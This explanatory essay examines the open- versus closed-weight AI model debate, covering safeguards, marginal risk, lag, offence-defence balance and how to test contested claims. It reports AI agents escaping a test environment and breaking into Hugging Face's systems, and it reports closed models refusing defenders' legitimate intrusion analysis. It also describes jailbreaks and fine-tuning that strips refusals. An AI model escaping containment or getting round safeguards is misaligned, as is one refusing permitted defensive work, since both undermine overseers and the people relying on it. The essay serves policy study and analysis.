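# Testing the Empirical Claims in the Dispute over Open and Closed AI Models

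## What open and closed models are, and how the dispute reached this point

The dispute over open and closed AI models is about whether the developers of the most capable systems should let anyone download them, or keep them on their own computers and sell access. A downloadable model comes as a very large file of numbers called weights. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, explains that the weights determine what a model produces from a given input, such as a typed question. Developers set the weights by training the model, which means a computer runs it on an enormous number of examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its outputs.

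Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Copying the finished file costs almost nothing. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, has 753 billion weights, according to its page on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. At two bytes per weight, the file is about 1.5 terabytes and fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Running the model takes far more hardware, and most users would rent a server.

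A closed model is one that people can use only through a website, an app or an API (a channel for requests from other software) that its developer controls. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Bengio and colleagues describe a finer scale, from models that no outsider can access, through services that let customers adjust a model without downloading it, to the unrestricted release of weights, training data and code. Most of the argument is about the step from API access to downloadable weights, because the developer loses control of the model at that point.

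"Open-weight" and "open source" mean different things, though the press often uses them interchangeably. Open-source software comes with everything needed to rebuild it and a licence that places few restrictions on users. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and training code, and some attach conditions. Meta's Llama models, for years the best-known open-weight family, carry a restrictive licence. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), whose headline uses the Chinese word for open-sourcing, reports that an organisation with annual turnover above $10 billion must pass a security review before it offers GLM-5.3 to others as a service.

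### What a developer keeps, and what publication gives up

Every request to a closed model passes through the developer's computers, which makes most safeguards possible. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual ones: the developer can check who its customers are, watch for misuse, filter requests and answers, and enforce its rules of use. The developer can also change the model or withdraw it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version.

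These powers have limits. Users find "jailbreaks", phrasings that get past the safeguards, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, suspects that no company can currently prevent them all. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company says it aims to make jailbreaks narrow or difficult to develop and to catch those that succeed, and that it keeps customers' data for 30 days to help catch them. Thieves could also steal a closed model's weights, which would leave the developer with none of these powers over the stolen copy, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025.

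Once the weights are public, the safeguards fail for different reasons. A filter is a separate program, so users who run the model on their own computers can leave it out. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but fine-tuning, which is further training on a modest set of examples, can undo them. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned to remove refusals. Monitoring stops because the developer no longer sees any traffic. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

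A developer cannot recall an open model once others have downloaded it. Hugging Face can delete a model from its site, which deters casual users, but anyone who already has a copy can pass it on. The French company Mistral released one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that NTIA notes was built to escape any single party's control. The Hugging Face page for GLM-5.3 has shown 410,074 downloads in a month, along with 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones. Downloads may overstate the number of users, since one person or automated system can download the same file many times, but even a small fraction of that number is more copies than anyone could trace. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai conceded that it would have no control over how people modified or used the model.

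Some control over a model remains after its weights are published, but it passes from the developer to others. The largest models usually run in commercial data centres, and NTIA points out that legal demands are more effective there than on a laptop. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise argues that export controls can still work after publication if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

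### What users gain

Users gain the control that the developer gives up. A hospital or bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patient or client data to another company. It can also modify the model. Other developers have adapted open weights to minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking at a small fraction of the cost of training a model from scratch.

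People who have downloaded an open model can keep using it indefinitely, which matters for research. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) observe in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that closed developers regularly retire old models, and a scientist who used one can then no longer repeat the experiment. The developer of an open model also can't refuse a particular use when people run the model themselves. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face investigated, the safeguards on leading American models blocked the work, so its staff turned to the open-weight GLM-5.2.

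Published weights also allow inspection, because researchers need the weights to study a model's inner workings. Casper and colleagues credit the release of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with making independent safety research possible on a system close to the best. But tracing a model's bias back to its source requires the training data, which a release of weights does not include.

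### Four terms

*Marginal risk* is the harm that open release adds beyond what closed models and existing technology already make possible. If an open-weight model repeats facts about a virus that are also on Wikipedia, it adds no marginal risk by doing so. NTIA also compares new releases with the open-weight models already in circulation, since a government can no longer withhold those. A weakness of the concept, Bengio and colleagues warn, is that small increases in risk from successive releases can each seem acceptable but add up to a large one.

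*Uplift* is how much better a person performs a task with a model than with the best alternative available to them. If novices with a model solve twelve of twenty problems and novices with a search engine solve ten, the uplift is two problems.

*Lag* is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model reaching the same level. If a closed model first passes some test in January and an open-weight model first passes it in October, the lag on that test is nine months.

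The *offence-defence balance* is whether an advance helps attackers or defenders more. A tool that finds flaws in software can favour either side, depending on whether the software's makers use it to find and fix the flaws before criminals exploit them.

### From Llama 2 to GLM-5.3

The argument took its present form in 2023, when Meta's Llama 2 was the leading open-weight model. In October of that year, researchers at MIT reported on what a malicious user could learn from open models about making pandemic pathogens, and urged policymakers to stop the spread of weights. They had not checked what the same user could learn from the web. OpenAI and the think tank RAND each later made that comparison, and neither found that people with a language model did significantly better than people with the internet alone. Stanford HAI's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), an article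 by Kapoor and his co-authors introducing their paper, treats the episode as a cautionary tale and blames much of the wider disagreement on imprecise claims.

Also in October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that led to NTIA's inquiry into open weights. The agency published more than 50 questions in February 2024 and received 332 comments. On 30 July 2024, it reported that there was not enough evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. NTIA's *FACT SHEET* (2024) recommends monitoring the risks and leaving the weights of existing models unrestricted. NTIA also noted that researchers mostly study models that are already out, so evidence that a model should have stayed closed may arrive only after its release, a problem that remains.

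Open-weight models then improved quickly. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. In August 2025, OpenAI published weights for the first time since 2019. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of open-weight ones.

The events of 2026 concerned software flaws more than pathogens. On 7 April Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan a general release. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to large technology and finance companies, the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could fix flaws before such abilities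 spread.

Two events in June showed the difference between closed and open releases. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Khawam writes that Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer worldwide. The government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards; Anthropic called the finding narrow and disputed that it justified a recall. The controls had been lifted by 1 July, when MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported the company's announcement that Fable 5 would return gradually and that US organisations could use Mythos 5. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, a date that SemiAnalysis, a research firm, takes from Hugging Face's records. Z.ai put the model's weights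 on Hugging Face under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive in use, and no order to the company could have switched off the copies that people then made.

Z.ai announced the successor, GLM-5.3, on 14 August. This time the company held back the weights for two weeks of safety tests, because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting flaws. During those weeks it let only selected security partners use the model, under controlled conditions. It published the weights on the evening of 28 August, as IT之家 reported the next day. Anthropic has widened access to its restricted models without publishing them. Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three tiers of access.

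### What makes a claim testable

Three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such cybersecurity skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes his warning. Z.ai promised an "open shield". Either of them may be right, but it is hard to name an observation that would show either to be wrong.

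A claim can be tested when it includes a quantity to measure, a comparison, a threshold and a date. The MIT study lacked a comparison. Setting the threshold in advance prevents people from treating a trivial difference as proof or dismissing a large one. The date matters because models change. In July 2024, NTIA wrote that no model, open or closed, offered help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons beyond what was already on the internet. During 2025, however, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

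"Open models are dangerous" has none of the four. One version that has them all concerns exploits, meaning working code that uses a software flaw to do something the owner did not permit:

> In a randomised trial completed by the end of 2027, novice programmers given GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed will write working exploits for at least twice as many flaws in a fixed set as novices given the best closed model on public sale with its safeguards on.

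If the ratio comes out at 1.3, the claim is false. That result would not show that open models are safe, since the trial counts exploits rather than victims and leaves out whatever defenders do with the same model. The twofold threshold is also arbitrary, and anyone who would find a smaller advantage alarming should choose a smaller number before the trial starts. The comparison needs the most care, because only a comparison with a closed model isolates what publishing the weights adds. If the second group had only a search engine, the novices with the open model might easily pass the threshold, but the trial would then measure what AI adds to an attacker's means.

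## The case for withholding weights and the case for publishing them

Hardly anyone in the dispute wants every model closed or every model open. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Three days earlier, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote in his first post on X that the world needs both open and closed frontier models, as The State of AI reported. The two men disagree about whether publishing the few most capable models at any given time does more harm than good.

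The argument for each answer is a series of steps, most of them factual claims. People who reach the same conclusion do not always agree on every step, and several of the writers below accept much of the other side's case.

### Why withhold the most capable weights

The argument for withholding runs:

1. Dangerous capabilities appear first in closed models.
2. Keeping those models closed for a while gives defenders a head start.
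3. Safeguards stop much of the misuse of closed models and little of the misuse of open-weight ones.
4. Nobody can undo a release.
5. If the possible harm is severe enough, even a small chance of it outweighs what publication would bring.

Anthropic acted on the first two steps when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview. Writing for the company, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe it in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Defenders with early access found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Brockman's *The Defender's Window* reports that OpenAI similarly began in 2026 to release its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders, and it urges other organisations to use the time that remains. ChatGPT found 13 issues on Brockman's own static website in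 about 15 minutes, then spent an hour fixing them. A hospital has far more to check, so on this view every extra month to prepare matters.

The head start is worth little if attackers can use the closed model too, so the case for withholding weights also depends on safeguards. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, holds that a model's danger depends on its safeguards as well as its abilities. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks it set, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark. Closed models' safeguards can also fail. Far.ai, another nonprofit, found hundreds of jailbreaks in closed models from xAI and Google. Papadatos's argument does not require perfect safeguards, though, and a developer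 can patch a closed model once it learns of a jailbreak but cannot patch other people's copies of an open one.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made irreversibility central to their argument in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. A developer that withholds a model can still publish it later, but cannot take it back once it is published. Writing when Llama 2 was still new, they did not think existing models were capable of the most extreme harms, but they expected later ones to be. They therefore concluded that some models should not be open, "at least not initially", but might become safe to publish as society grew more resilient.

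The machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University (Zhang, 2026). A test that could show a model was safe would remove much of the worry about publishing its weights. Without one, a developer that publishes must accept some risk that its testing missed a danger.

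Suppose that publishing a model brings benefits worth B and adds a probability p of a disaster that would do harm H. Publication is worthwhile only if B is larger than p × H. If the harm would be a thousand times the benefit, p must be below 0.1%. The decision then depends on p, which is smaller if attackers would soon have got the same help elsewhere, and smaller still if defenders use the published model to prevent disasters.

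Those who favour withholding weights doubt that defenders will prevent enough harm. In ordinary open-source software, people find and fix flaws, and users install the fixes. Seger and colleagues argue that AI models differ: finding their flaws is slow and expensive, the fixes are seldom simple, and nobody can ensure that they reach everyone who has built on the model. Papadatos argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Amodei worries most about biology. He fears that a sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defence takes years even when it goes as well as Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up the development of Covid-19 vaccines.

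The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) supports part of this case. Zhang notes that AISI and NTIA have both recognised restrictions on publishing frontier weights as one of the strongest safeguards available, but that neither has a clear mechanism for deciding when to use it. The length of any head start depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking, which AISI measures both on short tasks that test one skill and in simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish.

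### Why publish them

The opposing argument runs:

1. If one developer withholds its weights, another publishes equally capable ones within months.
2. Skilled attackers already have the means to do what they want.
3. Defenders outnumber attackers, and they need tools that do not refuse their requests.
4. Keeping the best models closed concentrates power in a few companies and governments.
5. Earlier alarms about open models did not come true.

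Joshua Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, puts open-weight models only a few months behind closed ones. He argues that stopping their spread would take more cooperation than the United States and China have managed over Taiwan, Iran or climate change. A commentary in Lawfare reaches the same conclusion, calls the effort to keep dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle", and says governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a Mythos-level model on their desk. This argument depends on the replacement time, which is how long it takes another developer to publish equally capable weights after one developer withholds its own. If it is three months, withholding the weights delays both the harms and the benefits of publishing them by three months.

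Restricting models may also divert effort from fixing software. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) makes this point about the US government, which tightened control over models in June while proposing to cut $700 million from its cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget. On this account, finding flaws was only part of the problem, because the people who fix software often could not keep up with the reports they already had.

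Saxe's argument about attackers starts with penetration tests, in which a company hires experts to break into its own systems. He says those experts nearly always succeed with traditional techniques, and that any skilled and well-funded gang can too, so a better tool adds little for them. In his view, defenders are losing, so they have more room to improve and a stronger motive to adopt AI quickly. He adds that AI has been able to write convincing scams for years without transforming crime.

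All this concerns skilled attackers and leaves out amateurs who could not break in before. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, considers such amateurs in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, written in the week that Anthropic announced Mythos. He roughly estimated that running a model of that class, with perhaps 8 trillion weights, would take about a hundred high-end chips and cost about $10,000 a day, putting it out of reach for most people who could download it. The barrier has turned out to be lower than he estimated, since GLM-5.3 has less than a tenth as many weights.

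Saxe thinks defenders have the advantage because they far outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and control the software under attack, so they can check it before release. To use that advantage, they need models that will do the work. Andrew Ng's *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026) cites closed models' refusal to help Hugging Face analyse an intrusion as proof that refusals hinder defenders. Studying an attack and planning one involve much of the same material, and a model often cannot identify who is asking. Ng compares a model to a hammer, which can be made only so safe, and argues that most of the effort should go into getting people to use it responsibly. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions more. In an August 2026 exchange with Brockman, which survives in a repost, he says the real danger is unequal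 power and resources between attackers and defenders.

The worry about concentrated power is both political and technical. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 200 companies have signed, describes a small number of closed models as single points of failure that attackers can breach and that may go wrong in ways outsiders cannot detect. Lambert objects to relying on one private company to judge the security of infrastructure that the whole world uses. The Stimson Center adds an example from June 2026. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, the service switched users to a weaker model without telling them if their requests looked like attempts at distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. After researchers protested, Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible. The government's order to cut off foreigners came the next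 day, and gave other countries a reason to prefer models that the US government cannot turn off.

Saxe draws a different conclusion from the same concern. He asks readers to imagine that 80% of the AI computing in democracies runs on models under China's indirect control, and that those models execute commands on servers everyone depends on. He thinks this danger far outweighs the extra help American open-weight models would give attackers. This is an argument for American companies to publish their weights, but someone who accepted it could still want Chinese companies to stop publishing theirs.

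Finally, advocates of publishing appeal to precedent. OpenAI held back the weights of GPT-2 in 2019 because people thought it dangerous, and the release of GPT-4 in 2023 set off a second round of warnings about open models. Lambert observes that both waves of warnings passed. The signatories of the open letter draw a comparison with the 1980s, when, in Lichtenberg's (2026) summary, some feared that governments would over-restrict open-source software. These precedents are evidence only to the extent that new models resemble old ones, and GPT-2 could not write an exploit. Lambert allows that hacking may prove to be a real red line. He also says that image generators crossed one some time ago, because anyone can now download one and make fake pictures of people without their consent, so by his account at least one kind of harm did arrive.

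### Positions in between

Several proposals try to keep part of the head start and part of the openness.

In a *staged release*, a developer widens access step by step, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* calls the two-week delay a temporary guardrail, in contrast to the lasting one at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws. Deciding how long the stages should last is difficult. Two weeks is enough to find many flaws, but rarely enough to get the fixes onto everyone's machines. A developer also has to be willing to stop if the tests go badly, which is hard if it has already promised a release date.

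Lambert's essay contains the same idea, though the delay it describes is unplanned. He calls it "a total blessing" that open-weight models take 6 to 18 months to reproduce what a closed laboratory can do, because the interval lets people watch the frontier while a useful open ecosystem grows behind it. In effect, the industry as a whole stages its releases, and the length of the stage depends on how fast the followers catch up. The Stimson Center also concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, as the first model of its kind, but rejects restriction as a lasting policy.

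*Trusted-partner access* keeps the weights closed permanently but relaxes the safeguards for people whom the developer has vetted. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI rejects both unrestricted release and limiting these capabilities to a few selected organisations. Security teams can apply to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme for a model that will help them analyse malware and respond to break-ins. Elsewhere OpenAI calls on AI companies to add funding, training and hands-on support, especially for the defenders of critical infrastructure who can least afford them. Saxe similarly wants frontier hacking abilities to be widely available in closed models, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse, but he also wants more American open weights. Seger and colleagues had proposed a similar arrangement for researchers and auditors, who would get deeper access than ordinary customers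 without being able to take a copy of the model.

This answers the complaint that safeguards obstruct defenders, at least for those who pass the vetting. The complaint about concentrated power remains, since a company or a government still decides who counts as a defender. Some defenders also have good reasons not to send their data to anyone else. Hugging Face valued GLM-5.2 partly because the company could use it to analyse the attack without handing logs and stolen credentials to a third party.

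The remaining proposal is *openness below a capability threshold*. Amodei would require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and exempt the weaker ones that start-ups and universities tend to build. He writes that whether open weights pose a greater risk should be determined by those tests rather than decided in advance. Many developers already have a voluntary version for their own models. Zhang describes these policies as if-then commitments, under which a company must add particular safeguards when a model passes a set level of capability in a field such as biology, and must not release the model at all if the level is high enough.

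A threshold is useful only if the tests behind it are reliable, so Krueger's objection that tests do not establish safety applies here too. The threshold also has to cover the relevant developers. Amodei accepts that testing would need to be global and include China, and he thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too. By contrast, the White House's voluntary framework so far reviews certain closed models for cyber risk and, The Next Web reports, does not cover open ones.

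A publication threshold fixed at the level of Mythos would soon forbid publishing models weaker than those anyone can already download. A threshold that moves with the best published model avoids this problem, but each release then makes the next one easier to justify, which is the cumulative risk that Bengio and colleagues warned about. Better safeguards might ease the dilemma. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in modules as one promising way to make open weights safer. If such methods withstood fine-tuning, the claim that safeguards cannot survive publication would be false, and the case for withholding would be much weaker.

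### Who stands to gain

Both sides have money at stake. Closed-model developers benefit from scrutiny of their open rivals, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warn of regulatory capture, in which rules meant to improve safety end up protecting the largest companies from competition. Ng makes the accusation outright. Amodei concedes that keeping American businesses away from open-weight models would shield companies like his, but says this has never been his goal.

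Nvidia sells the chips that run open-weight models, and Microsoft and Amazon, which also signed the letter, rent out the servers. A customer who stops paying a closed developer still has to pay for computing. Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models, and Z.ai sells subscriptions to the models it gives away. Lambert's own outlet, Interconnects AI, also signed. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies on the list by August, up from 25 on the first day.

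Companies' positions do not always match their commercial interests. Google and OpenAI signed the letter although both make money from closed models, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) remarks that this left Anthropic alone in defending a business model all three share.

A company's interest in a premise doesn't determine whether it is true. Nvidia would gain from the belief that open models help defenders whether or not they do, so its endorsement is very weak evidence to an outsider. The same is true of Anthropic's warnings. But a motive isn't evidence against a claim either. GLM-5.3 could let an amateur break into a hospital's systems even if the warning came from a competitor. Companies' interests have more effect on which experiments they run and which results they publish. The remedy is for someone else to repeat the experiments, which is easier with an open-weight model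 than with a closed one.

Admissions against the speaker's own interest deserve more weight. Brockman writes that OpenAI underestimated what its own models could do in a real attack. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* notes that the company had disbanded the team responsible for such assessments only weeks before. Z.ai delayed a flagship product because of what its tests showed.

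### What both sides accept and what they contest

The two sides share several premises, including that release is irreversible. The signatories of the open letter, including Microsoft, acknowledge that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. Both sides also accept that closed models are ahead by a matter of months and that attackers can strip an open-weight model of its refusals. Saxe goes further and says that attackers can fine-tune such models until they are more useful than closed ones. He expects attackers not to rely on closed models, because dedicated teams would monitor and block them. He thus concedes most of what the other side claims about safeguards. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he describes criminals directing teams of hacking agents in private, where no developer can see them, yet he still opposes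 withholding weights.

The two sides also partly agree about defence. Fasano and colleagues grant that GLM-5.3 can help people secure their systems, and Brockman thinks AI may eventually favour defenders, since models can learn to write safer code and to prove mathematically that a program is secure. Replying to Brockman's post, Delangue agreed that defenders need far better tools and asked for open models alongside closed ones. Amodei accepts that open weights widen access, give customers more control and, at least for some uses, strengthen competition.

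The sharpest disagreement is over the value of a few months' delay. Fasano and colleagues count the months after Mythos as a success because defenders used them to find flaws. The Stimson Center sees a short delay that distracted governments from fixing their systems. The length of the delay isn't enough to support either view. It also matters how many of the flaws people repaired in that time, and whether a developer that withholds its weights lengthens the delay at all or merely lets a competitor publish first.

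The two sides also disagree about how much an open-weight model adds to what attackers could already do. Saxe's penetration testers show that experts can manage without one, but they leave open how much it helps beginners, or experts who want to attack a thousand targets at once. The two sides disagree too about who gains more from the same model. Amodei rejects the letter's assumption that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, and considers the opposite at least as likely. Papadatos calls Delangue's version of the assumption overstated. Some of this disagreement may come from considering different periods, since attackers could gain more in the first year and defenders more over ten. Some of it comes from considering different threats, because a company can send a software fix to a billion devices overnight, but nobody can distribute a vaccine that fast.

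Both sides accept that GPT-2 did no great damage, but they disagree about whether this is evidence of how dangerous it would be to release a model that can find and exploit software flaws by itself.

No amount of data would settle how to weigh a small chance of catastrophe against a steady concentration of power, because people differ in how much they mind each. But Amodei also opposes concentrated power. His primary fear is that an authoritarian government will build the strongest AI and use it to secure permanent military superiority or to repress its own people, and he points out that such a government could train the model in secret and never publish it.

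## The dispute as a list of testable claims

Most premises on both sides are claims about how much harm a published model adds or prevents. Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing such a claim. They adapted the steps from threat modelling, the method computer-security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how.

Suppose the claim is that open-weight models will make email scams worse. A researcher who follows the framework would:

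1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources. Here it might be people with little technical skill who have a model write personalised emails to thousands of targets.
2. Establish the existing risk without open-weight models. Criminals already send personalised scams, and the losses from those are the starting point.
3. Describe the existing defences. Spam filters and the warnings built into operating systems stop some scams, whoever wrote them.
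4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Cheaper emails do little extra harm if the same filters catch them. A comparison with closed models also has to allow for jailbreaks.
5. Judge how easily defenders could respond to any new risk, for example by building better filters with the help of the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as whether writing the email was ever the expensive part of a scam.

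### What the framework showed in 2024

Kapoor and colleagues chose one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse and checked which steps it covered. Six of the seven were incomplete. The MIT study of pathogens lacked a comparison with the web and did not mention existing controls on buying the raw materials. Seger and colleagues warned that open models could help people write malware, but did not say who those people were, how common such attacks already were, or whether a jailbroken closed model would help as much. Musser showed that language models cut the cost of writing propaganda, but left out the cost of running the fake accounts that spread it, which Kapoor and colleagues expected to be larger.

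The exception was a study by Thiel and colleagues of computer-generated child sexual abuse images. They found that photorealistic images of this kind made up less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums they examined, and that most came from versions of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator. They also described how a surge of such images would burden police and moderators, and reviewed the possible defences and the weaknesses of each.

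An incomplete study can still be right. Kapoor and colleagues claimed only that the six studies could not, on their own, show that open models had increased the risk to society. Researchers who covered different steps were also, in effect, analysing different risks.

They then made two preliminary assessments of their own. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for tools that find software flaws automatically. Attackers had used free tools for this purpose for years, and the researchers knew of no confirmed case in which criminals had automated the search with an open model. Keeping a model closed would not obviously have helped either, since a developer can't easily tell misuse from ordinary security work. When the researchers showed ChatGPT and Llama 2 the same faulty code, both found the problem.

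Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of fake sexual images of real people to be considerable. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, but someone can fine-tune an open image model on one person's face and share it with people who have no skill. Many of these models run on a phone, so withdrawing them was no longer feasible. Kapoor and colleagues thought it more practical to act against the tailored versions and the sites that spread the images.

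Both assessments describe the evidence as of February 2024. The assessment of software flaws assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved. Models that build exploits on their own have since put that assumption in doubt.

The studies that the framework calls for are still scarce. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026, looking for four evaluation practices suited to open weights. It found one family whose developer had followed all four, while most developers had followed none. In November 2026, staff of Z.ai, a company that publishes its models' weights, and the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote in *Frontier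 Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) that most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with existing tools and closed models.

### Choosing the comparison

The fourth step requires a baseline, and the choice of baseline can decide the result. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes four in use: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. It found that at least six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred to competitors' models in their safety policies. Under such a policy, a company may relax its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that companies could go further and include the models they expect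 from competitors in the baseline, so that each behaves recklessly because it assumes the others will.

OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, the open-weight model it published in August 2025, shows how the choice of baseline can affect how dangerous a model looks. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace et al. (2026) fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. The result was still less capable than OpenAI's closed o3, and at most slightly better at biology than other open-weight models. They concluded that publishing gpt-oss would do limited net new harm. The same model might have looked much more dangerous if they had compared it with a search engine. The comparison with o3 is also about capability, and o3's safeguards might make it less useful to an attacker than its scores suggest.

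### Six contested claims

Six claims carry most of the dispute. The table gives a way to test each one.

| Claim | Quantity to measure | Comparison | Would count for withholding | Would count for publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lag | Months until an open-weight model matches a closed one on a fixed test, and the replacement time if one developer withholds | Months that defenders need to fix exposed systems | Both times are longer than defenders need | Both times are shorter than defenders need |
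| Added capability | Share of fixed attack tasks that people of a stated skill complete with the open-weight model, refusals removed | Similar people with the best closed model, safeguards on | The open-weight group does better by at least an agreed margin | The difference is below the margin, in a trial large enough to detect it |
| Offence-defence balance | Yearly damage when attackers and defenders both have the model | Yearly damage when neither has it | Damage rises | Damage falls |
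| Defender uptake | Time until defenders have found a flaw and most users have installed the fix | Time until attackers have a working exploit | Attackers usually finish first | Defenders usually finish first |
| Frequency of misuse | Confirmed attacks per year that involve open-weight models, and the damage they do | Attacks that involve closed models, adjusted for how much people use each kind | Attacks involve open-weight models more often than their share of use would predict | Attacks involve them no more often, and investigators could have identified them |
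| Benefits | Harm that people with the weights prevent, and the research and products they create | What the same people could do with a closed model | A closed model would have served nearly as well | Much of the work required the weights |

A finding of no difference is informative only if the researchers would have detected a difference if there were one. This is hardest to ensure for misuse, because nobody monitors downloaded models centrally. Casper and colleagues point out that this lack of monitoring makes it difficult to weigh harms against benefits.

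The offence-defence balance and defender uptake are separate claims because a model can help both sides equally and still leave one of them worse off. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a game in which an attacker and a defender race over the same flaws. The defender has to find the flaw, write a fix, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. The attacker needs only a working exploit, and can sometimes derive one from the fix. Giving both players the same better model at once did not help the defender and could make things worse, while giving it to the defender first did help. The players' abilities came from a panel of language models acting as experts, so the result follows from plausible assumptions and still needs testing against real attacks.

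People often combine several of these claims without testing any of them. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that open-weight models pose a limited threat of taking over from humans, even if companies learn to control only the closed ones. It assumes that open models trail closed ones by about six months, which would give people time to prepare, and that the offence-defence balance would favour people afterwards. A much shorter lag would weaken the first part of this argument but not the second.

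### Combining the claims

The framework of Kapoor and colleagues has no step for weighing marginal risk against benefits, as they acknowledge. A simple formula can do so for harm that people can express in money:

> Net extra harm from one release = L × [A × (s_open − s_closed) × D − B]

L is the replacement time in years. A is the number of serious attempted attacks each year, and s is the chance that an attempt succeeds, with the weights published (s_open) or withheld (s_closed). D is the average damage from a successful attack. B is the harm that defenders avert each year because they have the weights. If the result is positive, publishing does more harm than it prevents.

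The chance s_closed depends on the baseline, which should include everything attackers could use if this developer withheld its weights, such as older open-weight models and jailbroken closed ones. The formula uses the difference between the two chances, not their ratio, because the same percentage increase can mean very different amounts of harm. For example, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

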